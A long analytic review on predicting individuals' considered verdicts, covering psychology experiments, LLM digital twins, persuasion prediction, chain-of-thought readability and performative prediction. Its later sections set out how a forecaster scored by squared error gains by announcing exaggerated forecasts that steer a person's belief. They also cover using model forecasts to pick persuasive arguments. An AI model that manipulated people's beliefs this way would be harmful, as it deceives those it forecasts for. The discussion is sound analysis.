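In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) reviews later experiments that found the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in choices about sharing money. When people think it over and approve of sacrificing one person to save several, they have typically approved from the start. He concludes that thinking rarely replaces an intuitive answer. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which restricting deliberation lowered people's accuracy from 62% to 52% on a wide range of reasoning problems.

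People in these experiments don't think for very long, which is one reason not to conclude that Maya's first reaction has a 90% chance of lasting the week. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* tested a version in which participants had five seconds to give a first answer and had to consider their final answer for at least ten. The median time for a final answer was 14 seconds, or 41 seconds if participants also had to explain their reasoning.

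The first answers in that study weren't especially quick either. In the standard version, participants kept to the five-second limit only 24% of the time, and their median time was nine seconds. They also saw their first answer on the screen while deciding on the second, which may have encouraged them to stick to it. Bago and De Neys enforced their limit more strictly, discarding first answers that came too late. But De Neys accepts that nobody can be sure an experiment has prevented all deliberation, because there is no agreed point at which intuition ends.

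Still, participants in Bago and De Neys's experiments could have thought for longer and chose not to. Maya might do the same. If she has a week but spends only a few minutes of it thinking about compulsory voting, her first reaction will predict her verdict better than we would expect for someone with a week to think.

### When a first reaction is likely to change

A predictor can learn more from Maya's first reaction by asking how sure she is of it. In experiments on logic problems, *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* found that people were more likely to change an answer if it had felt less right at first. Evans and colleagues also found that confident fast judgments were less likely to change.

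Knowing how sure people are of their first reactions mainly helps a predictor set better odds. Suppose people are sure of half their first reactions and change 5% of those, and are unsure of the other half and change 21% of those, so they change 13% overall. The predictor should still forecast that every first reaction will last, and will be right 87% of the time. But giving different odds for the two groups lowers the mean squared error from 0.113 to 0.107. Knowing people's confidence would improve accuracy only if, at some level of confidence, they reversed more than half of their reactions.

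First reactions tend to last, perhaps because people don't bother to reconsider, or because slow thinking continues the process that produced the first reaction. Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested the second explanation on 128 people in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. Each person chose between two stocks 60 times, with advice from four experts whose past accuracy they knew. One group was told to decide quickly and intuitively, and the other to take their time and reflect.

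Forst and Glöckner compared several models of how people made these choices. Three of the models follow rules:

- Go with the most reliable expert who prefers one of the stocks.
- Count the recommendations for each stock.
- Add up the recommendations, giving more weight to reliable experts.

The alternative was a network that connects experts and stocks as nodes. Activation passes back and forth between them until the network settles on one stock and the evidence for it. This network best accounted for most people's choices, decision times and confidence in both groups. People who took their time chose better, but there was no sign that more of them followed step-by-step rules.

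If Maya's reflection works like this, her first reaction comes early in a process that will often lead to the same verdict. But the participants had everything they needed on the screen, while Maya has a week to find new information. Under the network model, deliberation mainly checks and adjusts the information people are using, so a first reaction should be least reliable when a person has a lot left to learn or recall.

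### Unfamiliar arguments about climate change

Arguments that people actually use in political debates are a better comparison for Maya's case. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, took such arguments from a website that collects the cases for and against controversial claims. American participants rated how much they agreed with six of them. Half of the arguments supported the view that humans are warming the planet and half opposed it. Some participants had 28 seconds per argument while also having to remember a pattern of dots, and others had no time limit.

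When people were free to think, their ratings of arguments against human-caused warming moved towards what they already believed. In both main studies, participants who believed in climate change agreed with these arguments about 8 points less, while those who doubted it agreed more, by 13 points in one study and 10 in the other. Neither group's ratings of arguments for human-caused warming changed significantly.

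Bago and colleagues suspected that this was because most people had already heard the arguments for human-caused warming and so didn't need time to work out what they thought of them. They asked another 4,733 people to rate how familiar each argument was, from 0 to 100. Arguments for human-caused warming averaged 53, and those against it 42. Thinking strengthened the influence of prior beliefs more when an argument was less familiar, with a correlation of −0.64 across arguments.

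First reactions seem to be a poorer guide to considered verdicts when the argument is unfamiliar. A predictor who also knows what Maya already believes can do better, because those beliefs indicate which way her verdict is likely to move. Suppose Maya objects to compulsion but is impressed by the polarization argument when she first reads it. The climate results suggest lowering the odds that she will still accept it at the end of the week, and the predictor wouldn't need to know which objections will occur to her to make that adjustment.

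The results also suggest that it would probably be more useful to know what Maya thinks about compulsion, or about the causes of polarization, than how she votes. Party membership and beliefs about climate change were both related to how people rated the arguments, but only the influence of beliefs grew when people had time to think. Party and beliefs were only moderately correlated (0.34 and 0.44 in the two studies), and most Republicans in the sample believed in human-caused climate change.

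Psychologists disagree about why thinking has this effect. People may be trying to protect opinions they are attached to, or they may reasonably distrust a claim that conflicts with everything else they know. Bago and colleagues favour the second explanation but admit that their data can't rule out the first. The predictor doesn't need to settle this, because both explanations lead to the same forecast here.

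These findings may not apply fully to Maya, for several reasons. The main results compare separate groups of hurried and unhurried participants, so they don't show how many individuals changed their minds. An 8-point shift in average agreement could come from many small changes or a few large ones. The hurried participants had 28 seconds, which is longer than a first reaction. Only about 15% of the sample doubted human-caused climate change, so the estimates for that group are less precise. The unhurried participants were free to think but didn't have to do so for any length of time, let alone a week.

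### Talking it over

Maya may also discuss the argument with other people during the week. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* compared people's judgments when they answered intuitively, after they had deliberated, and after a group discussion. The share of utilitarian judgments, which favour sacrificing one person to save more, fell at each stage:

| | Utilitarian judgments |
|---|---|
| Intuition | 52.9% |
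| Deliberation | 43.7% |
| Group discussion | 37.0% |

A predictor who surveyed these people's intuitions and forecast the majority view for everyone would have predicted utilitarian judgments, and would have been right only 37% of the time after the discussion. Predicting that each person would keep their first reaction would probably have worked better, but it could have been right at most 84% of the time, because the share of utilitarian judgments fell by 16 percentage points, so at least 16% of judgments must have changed. Its accuracy could be much lower if some people changed in the opposite direction.

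Deliberation also had the opposite effect to the one in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, where a second chance to think raised the share of utilitarian choices on one class of dilemmas. The new study took place in an "interdependent culture" (the phrase is from its title), which may partly explain the difference. A predictor can't assume that more thought pushes moral judgments in the same direction every time.

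Discussion makes Maya's verdict depend on whom she talks to. If people met in random groups of five and everyone adopted their group's majority view, support for the utilitarian answer would fall from 43.7% to about 38%, close to the 37% in the study. The match may be a coincidence, and real groups rarely reach complete agreement. But if discussion works even roughly like this, a predictor could learn a lot by asking Maya's colleagues what they think.

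This study isn't a strong test of whether one can predict verdicts on new arguments. Dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several are well known, so some participants may already have had an opinion. The discussion was also in addition to the deliberation, so the extra time could explain some of the later fall.

### Verdicts that take hours or weeks

Nobody in these experiments had to think about a question for as long as Maya will. Long deliberation is expensive to study. Ought, one of the two organisations behind the 2018 dataset, gives the example of a judgment that takes five hours of deliberation and research on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. Researchers would have to pay for all five hours to get a single data point.

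Evans and colleagues thought about using existing collections of considered judgments, such as legal verdicts and referees' scores for academic papers, but these don't include first reactions. They also don't record how much work went into each judgment, so a referee's score could reflect ten minutes of reading or two hours.

These collections could still test predictions from past records. A researcher could give a predictor a judge's earlier decisions and some basic facts about a new case, but not the legal arguments. If the predictor did much better than the base rate, that would be good evidence that considered verdicts can be predicted without replicating the reasoning, since judges often deliberate for a long time. It would be weaker evidence about verdicts on new arguments, because many cases depend on arguments the judge has heard before, so the researcher would have to separately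 score the cases that raise a new one.

One advantage of using referees' scores is that a paper is supposed to contain something new. Evans and colleagues began collecting data for a similar third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work. The right answer depends on the researcher, so a predictor would have had to learn what each person cares about. However, too few volunteers took part for Evans and colleagues to use the data.

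## How well learned models predict responses to new arguments

The best method in the 2018 study by Evans and colleagues used neither the text of a question nor the identity of the person answering it. A language model can use both, and it can predict a person's response to an argument that nobody else has judged.

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. To predict how Maya would answer a new question, researchers give the model a record of her and instruct it to answer as she would. They call a model used this way a digital twin. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a common version, in which researchers give the model a person's answers to a long survey, then test it on questions they held back. Other twins use interviews, such as the two-hour ones by Park and colleagues, or the person's own writing.

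In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave models either people's survey answers word for word or a prose summary of them. When the models had each person's full record, predictions from the word-for-word version were always more accurate. The summaries could lose detail. For example, one woman had picked the lowest of six options, "Does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed, but her summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed, which omits how strongly she disagreed.

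This procedure doesn't determine how the model gets from the record to an answer. The model might take the shortcuts that Park and colleagues describe, judge the argument itself, or go through the considerations that would occur to Maya, in the same order. The last would come close to replication. A single forecast can combine all three methods, and a correct forecast doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers can learn more by changing what the model receives, or whether it writes out any reasoning before it answers.

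### Twins and new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, reasoning ability and background. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. Each twin answered the same questions as its human. The test was unusually large, covering 1,784 people and 164 outcomes.

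Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether the twins differ from one another in the way the people do.

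| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding the hundreds of other answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

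Correlation can rise without accuracy rising because twins can capture how people differ while still getting each person's answer wrong. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, but all four twins are off by one point. Similarly, a model could correctly rate Maya as more hostile to compulsory voting than her neighbour and still get both verdicts wrong.

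The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people the twins represented. Correlations were also lower on political questions, which suggests that forecasts about compulsory voting may be less accurate.

The twins also seem to have done worse with new material. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the first. A model's success with long-debated arguments may therefore overstate how well it would do with one that is new to both the model and Maya.

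*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an earlier test of digital twins from the same dataset. The twins reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's own consistency when they answered again. However, that test had no demographic baseline, and Peng and colleagues found that demographics alone predict answers to new questions about as well as twins do.

The agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews did better against this baseline. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, these agents reached 83% of people's own consistency on a standard social survey, compared with 74% for agents given only demographics, but only 66% on economic games. Peng and colleagues note that the data aren't public and that outsiders can't tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They also note that the study's high correlations compare answers across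 questions for each person. A predictor that gives everyone the average answer can score well on that measure, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results are the most favourable to twins. They tested the models on 183 questions, using 500 participants in a long-running German household panel. One model scored between 0.65 and 0.66 without personal information, and 0.762 when given 38 demographic facts and answers to 728 other questions. That is a gain of almost 11 points, compared with 1.4 in the study by Peng and colleagues. The best twins reached an accuracy of 0.788, and the highest correlation was 0.59.

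Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that each answer in the German panel carries more information about the individual. The type of question probably matters too. Only seven of the 183 questions (about 4%) were about attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics such as employment, housing, migration and taxes. Somebody's rent and job are fairly easy to infer from hundreds of other facts about their household. A verdict on an unfamiliar argument is more like the questions that Peng and colleagues asked, so their results are the better guide to Maya's case.

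One finding from the German panel may still apply to new arguments. Giving the model a person's full record instead of just demographics raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the questions where its default answer was most often wrong, but by only 2.2 points where it was usually right. If most people like Maya would reject the argument, a detailed record mainly helps to show whether she is an exception.

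A person's own writing seems to be a weaker basis for prediction. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from texts those people had written. Most models' predictions stayed near the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

### Who changes their mind after reading a reply

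The twins answered survey questions, but Maya's predictor has to forecast her response to an argument. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this kind of forecast more directly with data from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to change it. When a reply succeeds, the poster marks it with a delta.

Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models read each post with one reply at a time and judged whether the reply would change the poster's view. They were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and GPT-5.5 did best. If GPT-5.5's "yes" and "no" predictions were equally reliable, turning them into probabilities would give a squared error of about 0.242, compared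 with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change of mind in 37.6% of all cases and missed a real one in 8.0%, while GLM-4.7's errors were mostly missed changes. Even so, the models' predictions matched one another much more closely than any model's predictions matched the posters' verdicts, so averaging the predictions would remove only some of the error.

Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that the post hadn't, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of new content, but the models' judgments favoured replies that stayed close to the post. The models also gave too much weight to credentials and personal experience, and too little to purely emotional appeals. The preference for replies close to the post is the most worrying error for Maya's predictor, because an argument that is new to her is likely to contain something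 she hasn't thought about.

This test was hard partly because the models had only one post from each poster. Knowing how stubborn a poster was could not help either, because every poster in the data had accepted one reply in the pair and not the other. In practice, a predictor could use both a person's stubbornness and other background about them. The labels also contain errors, since a reply that earned no delta at first may have persuaded the poster after further discussion.

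The posters' responses also differ from Maya's considered verdict. A delta records that someone announced a change of view in an online discussion, but not how long they thought about it or whether they still held the new view several weeks later. The survey answers in the twin studies were also given on the spot. A model that forecasts such responses well might be worse at predicting verdicts reached after a week's reflection, when people have had time to find objections and forget why they were impressed.

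### Writing out the reasoning first

If good forecasts require going through the target's reasoning, a model that first writes out this reasoning should do better than the same model answering directly. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared the two on the German panel, using three models, two forms of record and five amounts of information about each person. These are the average changes when the models reasoned first:

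| | Change in accuracy | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | −0.2 points | +0.036 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.8 points | +0.073 |
| Ministral 3 | +1.6 points | −0.015 |

Gemma 4 provides the cleanest comparison of results with and without reasoning, because the researchers used the same model both times and changed only the instructions. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, they switched to separate versions trained to reason, so other differences between the versions may have affected the results. Reasoning helped Gemma 4 tell people apart somewhat better but didn't bring its answers closer to theirs overall. With reasoning, its accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average when it worked from prose summaries and rose by 1.2 points when it had the original answers.

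Reasoning also made each prediction take about three times as long with Ministral 3, five times as long with Gemma 4 and 21 times as long with Qwen 3.

In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave three models only demographic facts about 100 participants in the World Values Survey and had them predict the participants' answers to 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. GPT-4o mini, for instance, got 40% of the gender questions and 41% of the political ones right with or without it. All the methods did only slightly better than random guessing.

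One of their examples shows how written reasoning can mislead by sounding plausible when it evidently isn't the person's own. A man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education had agreed that university is more important for boys than for girls. A model writing in his voice predicted that he would strongly disagree, reasoning that he valued education equally for both despite the norms of the past.

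Reasoning doesn't seem to help with forecasts for groups either. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test how well models predict what share of a group would choose each answer. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally popular.

| | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
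| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |

*What Would GPT Click* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about where people first click on a web page.

Hu and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes a model too rational, since people often answer by rules of thumb. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also warns that reasoning could shift a model's predictions from the choices people make towards the ones they ought to make. If this explanation is right, the results may not apply to considered verdicts, because people answered these surveys quickly. Reasoning might help more when the model is predicting someone who has also reasoned for a week. A direct test would need people to reflect on an argument for a set period, which none of these four studies required.

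"Direct" prediction may still involve reasoning. A model performs a great deal of computation before it produces its first word, and some of this could correspond to steps in the target's thinking. The comparisons show only that writing the steps down adds little.

Even a large improvement in prediction wouldn't show that a model had replicated anyone's reasoning. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason before they predict the next line of a conversation. The training rewards any reasoning that raises the probability the model gives to the person's real reply. To predict Maya's reply, a model could reason that "people who dislike fines usually reject this", which could help even if the thought never occurred to her.

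Chen and colleagues also varied the point of view the models took. In one version, the models played the poster and judged whether the reply had changed their own view, which resembles the pretending that simulation theorists describe. In the other, they predicted the poster's response as outside observers. All eight models predicted fewer changes of mind as observers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted too many changes as the poster and too few as an observer, but its total error rate was similar in both roles, at 45.6% and 46.8% respectively.

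One can also ask whether a model's own final answer is readable from its internal state before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a method for yes-or-no questions. Researchers record the model's internal activity just before it starts to reason, average it separately for the questions it goes on to answer "yes" and "no", and check which average a new case resembles. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cites one study that could read answers early on easy questions, but another in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end. It also warns that such a method may detect the words a model is about to write rather than the conclusion it will reach. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the written steps matter by deleting them one at a time. In most general-purpose models, fewer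 than 18% of deletions changed the answer, but in o4-mini, which was trained to reason, 88% did on a set of maths problems. So an observer can sometimes predict a model's answer without its written reasoning, but probably not when the model relies on that reasoning to work out the answer.

### The case for simulating thought

Li, Wu and colleagues defend the opposite view in a 2025 position paper, *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*. They argue that language models imitate what people say without representing how those people form and revise their beliefs. In a simulated town meeting, for example, the residents might agree on a flood insurance plan although none of them has gone through any reasoning that supports it.

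They propose a framework called GenMinds, which works as follows:

1. A language model interviews a person about the reasons for their views, with questions such as "why do you support X?"
2. The program turns the answers into a graph. Each node is a concept, and each arrow means that the person thinks one thing affects another.
3. To predict the person's response to a new situation, the program changes one node and calculates what happens to the others.

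In their example, a person says that people worry less about surveillance cameras if they know how the authorities use the data. When the program sets "transparency" to high, the probability that this person is concerned about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that they oppose surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

This could help predict responses to new arguments because the program can reuse parts of the graph. Suppose Maya said in her interview that fines make compulsory voting unfair, and that she opposes it for that reason. The program can then predict that she will be more receptive to an argument for compulsory voting without fines, even if she has never discussed that version.

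Li and colleagues consider the objection that people often make up their reasons afterwards, so a model that does the same is realistic. They reply that human justifications still draw on memory, values and beliefs about causes. Even if so, the reasons Maya gives in an interview may not be the ones that determine her verdict. If she mentions fines because they are easy to explain but really objects to compulsion itself, the graph will predict the wrong response to the version without fines.

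The comparisons of direct and reasoned prediction are evidence against a simple version of the claim, that a model will predict people better if it writes out their thoughts. They don't refute Li and colleagues' proposal, because in their position paper Li and colleagues also criticise step-by-step prompting, among other methods, for producing plausible text with no stable beliefs behind it. Supporters of the proposal could even cite the poor results of Peng and Chen as the expected result of using models that don't simulate thought. But the models may also have done poorly because their records left out important information, or because people's answers are partly random.

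Li and colleagues give no figures on whether GenMinds predicts people's answers better than existing methods. Their proposed benchmark, RECAP, would score how closely a model's graph matches a person's and how sensibly the model revises its beliefs. A high score would show that a model represents someone's stated reasoning, which is useful for understanding why people object to a policy, but not that predicting their verdicts requires such a representation.

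Researchers could test whether a person's own reasoning helps predict their verdicts by interviewing people about voting and having them judge a new argument a week later. One model would forecast each verdict from a graph of the person's reasoning, another from the plain interview transcript, and a third from the graph of someone else with similar demographics and opinions. If the first model clearly did best, the person's own reasoning would be providing information missing from the other models. If the first and third did equally well, the graphs would be helping for some other reason.

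### Persuading many people and predicting one

Language models persuade people much better than we might expect from these forecasts. Chen and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which model-written arguments were at least as persuasive as human-written ones, especially when the models tailored them to the audience. However, these experiments measure an average effect, which can be large and precisely known even when individual verdicts are hard to predict.

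Suppose 25% of people similar to Maya accept the usual version of an argument, and a model writes a better version that 35% accept. An experiment with thousands of participants could establish the ten-point difference with high confidence. But someone who predicts each person's verdict from the new acceptance rate alone would have a mean squared error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, up from 0.1875 for the usual version. Individual verdicts on the more persuasive version are harder to predict because the group is more evenly divided.

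The ten-point difference could also be the net result of changes in opposite directions. The new version may have persuaded another 20% of people but lost 10% who would have accepted the usual one.

Averages are easier to predict because individual differences cancel out. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins estimated the average human answer about as well as a survey of ten people would. That isn't very accurate, but it requires no human participants. A model can estimate averages this well and still be almost unable to predict which people will give which answers.

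### Choosing an argument by its forecast

If a predictor forecasts Maya's verdict on many arguments and someone picks the argument with the highest forecast, that forecast will usually be too high, even if the forecasts are right on average.

Suppose a predictor forecasts Maya's chance of accepting each of twenty arguments for compulsory voting. Her real chances vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the forecast errors have the same standard deviation. The highest forecast will then be about 76% on average, but her real chance of accepting that argument will be only about 63%. The argument with the highest forecast usually got it partly because it is good and partly because the predictor overrated it. On average, the forecasts miss her real chance by 8 points across all twenty arguments, but by 13 to 14 points for the one with the highest forecast.

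The predictor can correct for this by moving every forecast towards the base rate. In this example, moving halfway turns 76% into 63%. But the right correction depends on how large the errors are. A predictor who has learned their size from ordinary arguments can still go wrong when someone repeatedly rewrites an argument to raise its forecast, because the rewriting will tend to add whatever the model gives too much weight to.

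The ChangeMyView results suggest what that might be. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credentials had the highest success rate, both actual and predicted. On average, the models predicted that 66% of these replies would succeed, but only 57% did. Some of this gap may reflect a general tendency to predict too many changes of mind. But the models also overestimated the effect of credentials more generally, so choosing replies by their forecasts would favour those that cite experts and personal experience more than the posters' responses justify.

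These errors do little to prevent misuse. Someone who wants to influence many people doesn't need to know what Maya in particular will conclude. In the example, choosing an argument by forecast raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 63%, even though the forecast is 13 points too high. Because the choice depends on what people will accept, it can favour a bad argument over a good one.

A model that predicts verdicts accurately on a random sample of arguments may be less accurate on the argument it ranks highest. Anyone who uses a model to choose arguments should therefore check its accuracy on the ones it selected, using verdicts collected after the selection.

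## Whether a prediction can stay true once the person is told it

Suppose the predictor now tells Maya, before her week of thinking begins, that she has a 70% chance of accepting the argument for compulsory voting. She may take this as a sign that the argument is good, or she may resent it and look harder for objections. Either way, a forecast that was right while the predictor kept it private can become wrong once she hears it.

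A prediction is reflexive if announcing it changes the chance that it comes true. It is self-fulfilling if the chance rises and self-defeating if the chance falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of each. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, and drivers switch to it and fill it.

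*Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's narrower definition, in which a self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. If Maya was going to accept the argument anyway, a prediction that she would accept it wouldn't count, even if hearing it made her acceptance more certain.

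A person can make a prediction false without being told it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) describes an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, so he drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. This effect depends on the person working out the prediction and caring about it.

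### A contrarian can't hear a correct yes-or-no prediction

Suppose Maya always does the opposite of what the predictor tells her she will do. She rejects the argument if told she will accept it, and accepts it if told she will reject it. There are only two verdicts, so every yes-or-no prediction she hears is false.

A prediction can still be correct if Maya isn't told it. A predictor who knows that her dislike of compulsion would lead her to reject the argument can write "reject" in a notebook and be right. If Maya would defy a prediction she is told, someone who overhears it can also forecast her verdict by reversing it. Scriven points out that this helps less when there are many options. A bystander who knows that John the cook will avoid the breakfast someone predicted still has to guess which of thousands of other breakfasts he will make.

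Contrarians of this kind are easier to imagine for choices than for considered verdicts. Maya can say "I reject it" just to spite the predictor, but accepting the argument means believing it, and people can't usually adopt a belief at will. A forecast could still affect what she believes by changing which objections she looks for, but that effect is likely to be weaker and less reliable than a decision to do the opposite.

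### The fixed-point result

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts can't be relied on, because an authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with one about election forecasts. Both papers showed that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the effect of the announcement and still be right.

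Let f(p) be the chance that Maya accepts the argument after hearing that her chance is p. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, so that it remains correct after she has heard it. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. The proof is short:

1. Consider the gap f(p) − p, which is the amount by which her real chance exceeds the announced one.
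2. At p = 0 the gap can't be negative, because her chance of accepting can't be below 0.
3. At p = 1 the gap can't be positive, because her chance can't be above 1.
4. A continuous quantity can't get from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero, so the gap is zero for some p between 0 and 1.

When a forecast consists of several numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job. It is also the theorem behind Christiano's oracle J.

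Four made-up versions of Maya show what can happen:

| | f(p) | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.3 + 0.5p | 60% |
| Resister | 0.9 − 0.8p | 50% |
| Contrarian | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| Conformist | 0.1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 10% and 90% |

The follower becomes more likely to accept when she hears a higher forecast, but her chance rises by only half a percentage point for each point the forecast rises. If she hears 60%, her chance is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 60%, so the forecast is accurate. The resister becomes less likely to accept when she hears a higher forecast, but some forecast is still accurate after she hears it, so resisting forecasts isn't enough to make them all wrong. No forecast is accurate for the contrarian, because her chance of accepting jumps when the forecast crosses 50%.

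The conformist's response also jumps, but it crosses the line where f(p) = p in a way that leaves two self-consistent forecasts. If the forecaster announces 10%, the conformist will probably reject the argument, and if the forecaster announces 90%, she will probably accept it. Both forecasts are accurate, so the forecaster in effect chooses the conformist's verdict, and checking the announced odds against the outcomes would not reveal this.

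### When responses jump

Scriven objects that sudden jumps are plausible in real elections, because the predicted winner changes at 50%. Suppose 55% of voters would support Smith without a forecast, but 10% of all voters are Smith supporters who switch sides if they hear that he will win. Any forecast above 50% then leaves him with 45%, and any forecast of 50% or below leaves him with 55%, so no announced share is correct. If only 3% switch, a forecast of 52% is correct, because too few voters switch to reverse the result.

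Continuity can also fail when we forecast a single person. If each possible announcement would definitely lead Maya to accept or definitely lead her to reject, f can only take the values 0 and 1, so it must jump somewhere unless every announcement leads to the same verdict.

A predictor who doesn't know exactly where the jump is can still have a continuous f if f is the predictor's own best estimate. Suppose Maya accepts only when the forecast is below some threshold, and the predictor thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 70%. Then f(p) falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over that range, and a forecast of 50% is self-consistent. The same is true of a crowd of contrarians whose thresholds are spread evenly over that range, since half will accept on hearing 50%. But this forecast predicts any one member's verdict no better than a coin toss.

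Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved market, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can sometimes find a self-consistent forecast by trial and error, announcing a number, observing how often people accept, and then announcing that rate to the next group. These are the first few announcements, starting from 0%:

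| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0% | 30% | 45% | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| Resisters | 0% | 90% | 18% | 76% | 30% | 66% |

The followers' numbers climb steadily towards 60%. The resisters' numbers alternate between above and below 50%, getting closer to it each time. Both converge because a one-point change in the forecast changes each group's chance of accepting by less than one point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem of this kind for machine learning models that developers retrain on data influenced by the models' earlier versions.

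The procedure assumes that the same announcement always has the same effect. Maya may respond differently to a sixth forecast than to the first, especially if she notices that the forecaster keeps changing it. The procedure is therefore better suited to large numbers of similar people than to one person.

### A forecaster with a reason to exaggerate

Even a forecaster who knows f may not announce the self-consistent forecast. If Maya is a follower and the predictor wants to minimize expected squared error, the best announcement is 100%:

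| Announced chance | Real chance of acceptance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Announcing 100% overstates her chance of accepting by 20 points. It still scores better than the correct 60%, because pushing her towards acceptance makes her verdict less uncertain. In general, the expected error is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which for the follower simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so announcing a higher chance always improves the score.

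Scoring by squared error is sure to reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

Research on performative prediction studies such effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can score well. "Learning" means fitting the forecast to how people currently behave, and "steering" means changing their behavior so that they become easier to predict. Suppose the predictor has been telling followers 60% and switches to 100%. If they went on accepting 60% of the time, the squared error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. But the new announcement raises their acceptance rate to 80%, which lowers the error to 0.20, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

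In the same terms, the 60% forecast is "performatively stable" because no other forecast would better fit the verdicts that follow its announcement. The 100% forecast is "performatively optimal" because it has the lowest error once its own effects are included. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. A forecaster who has only announced 60% sees matching acceptance rates and has no data on what a different announcement would do.

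In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. Let f be the function from the forecast made to the probability the forecaster then believes. They prove that if f is smooth and drawn at random in a suitable way, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent, for a broad class of scoring rules that reward honesty in ordinary forecasting.

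The resister is a rare exception because her self-consistent forecast of 50% also scores best, which happens because it is exactly halfway between 0% and 100%. If her response were 0.8 − 0.8p instead, the self-consistent forecast would be 44.4%, but the best-scoring one would be 46.2%. Told 46.2%, she would accept only 43.1% of the time. The incentive to mislead her is small in this case, since doing so improves the squared error by less than 0.001.

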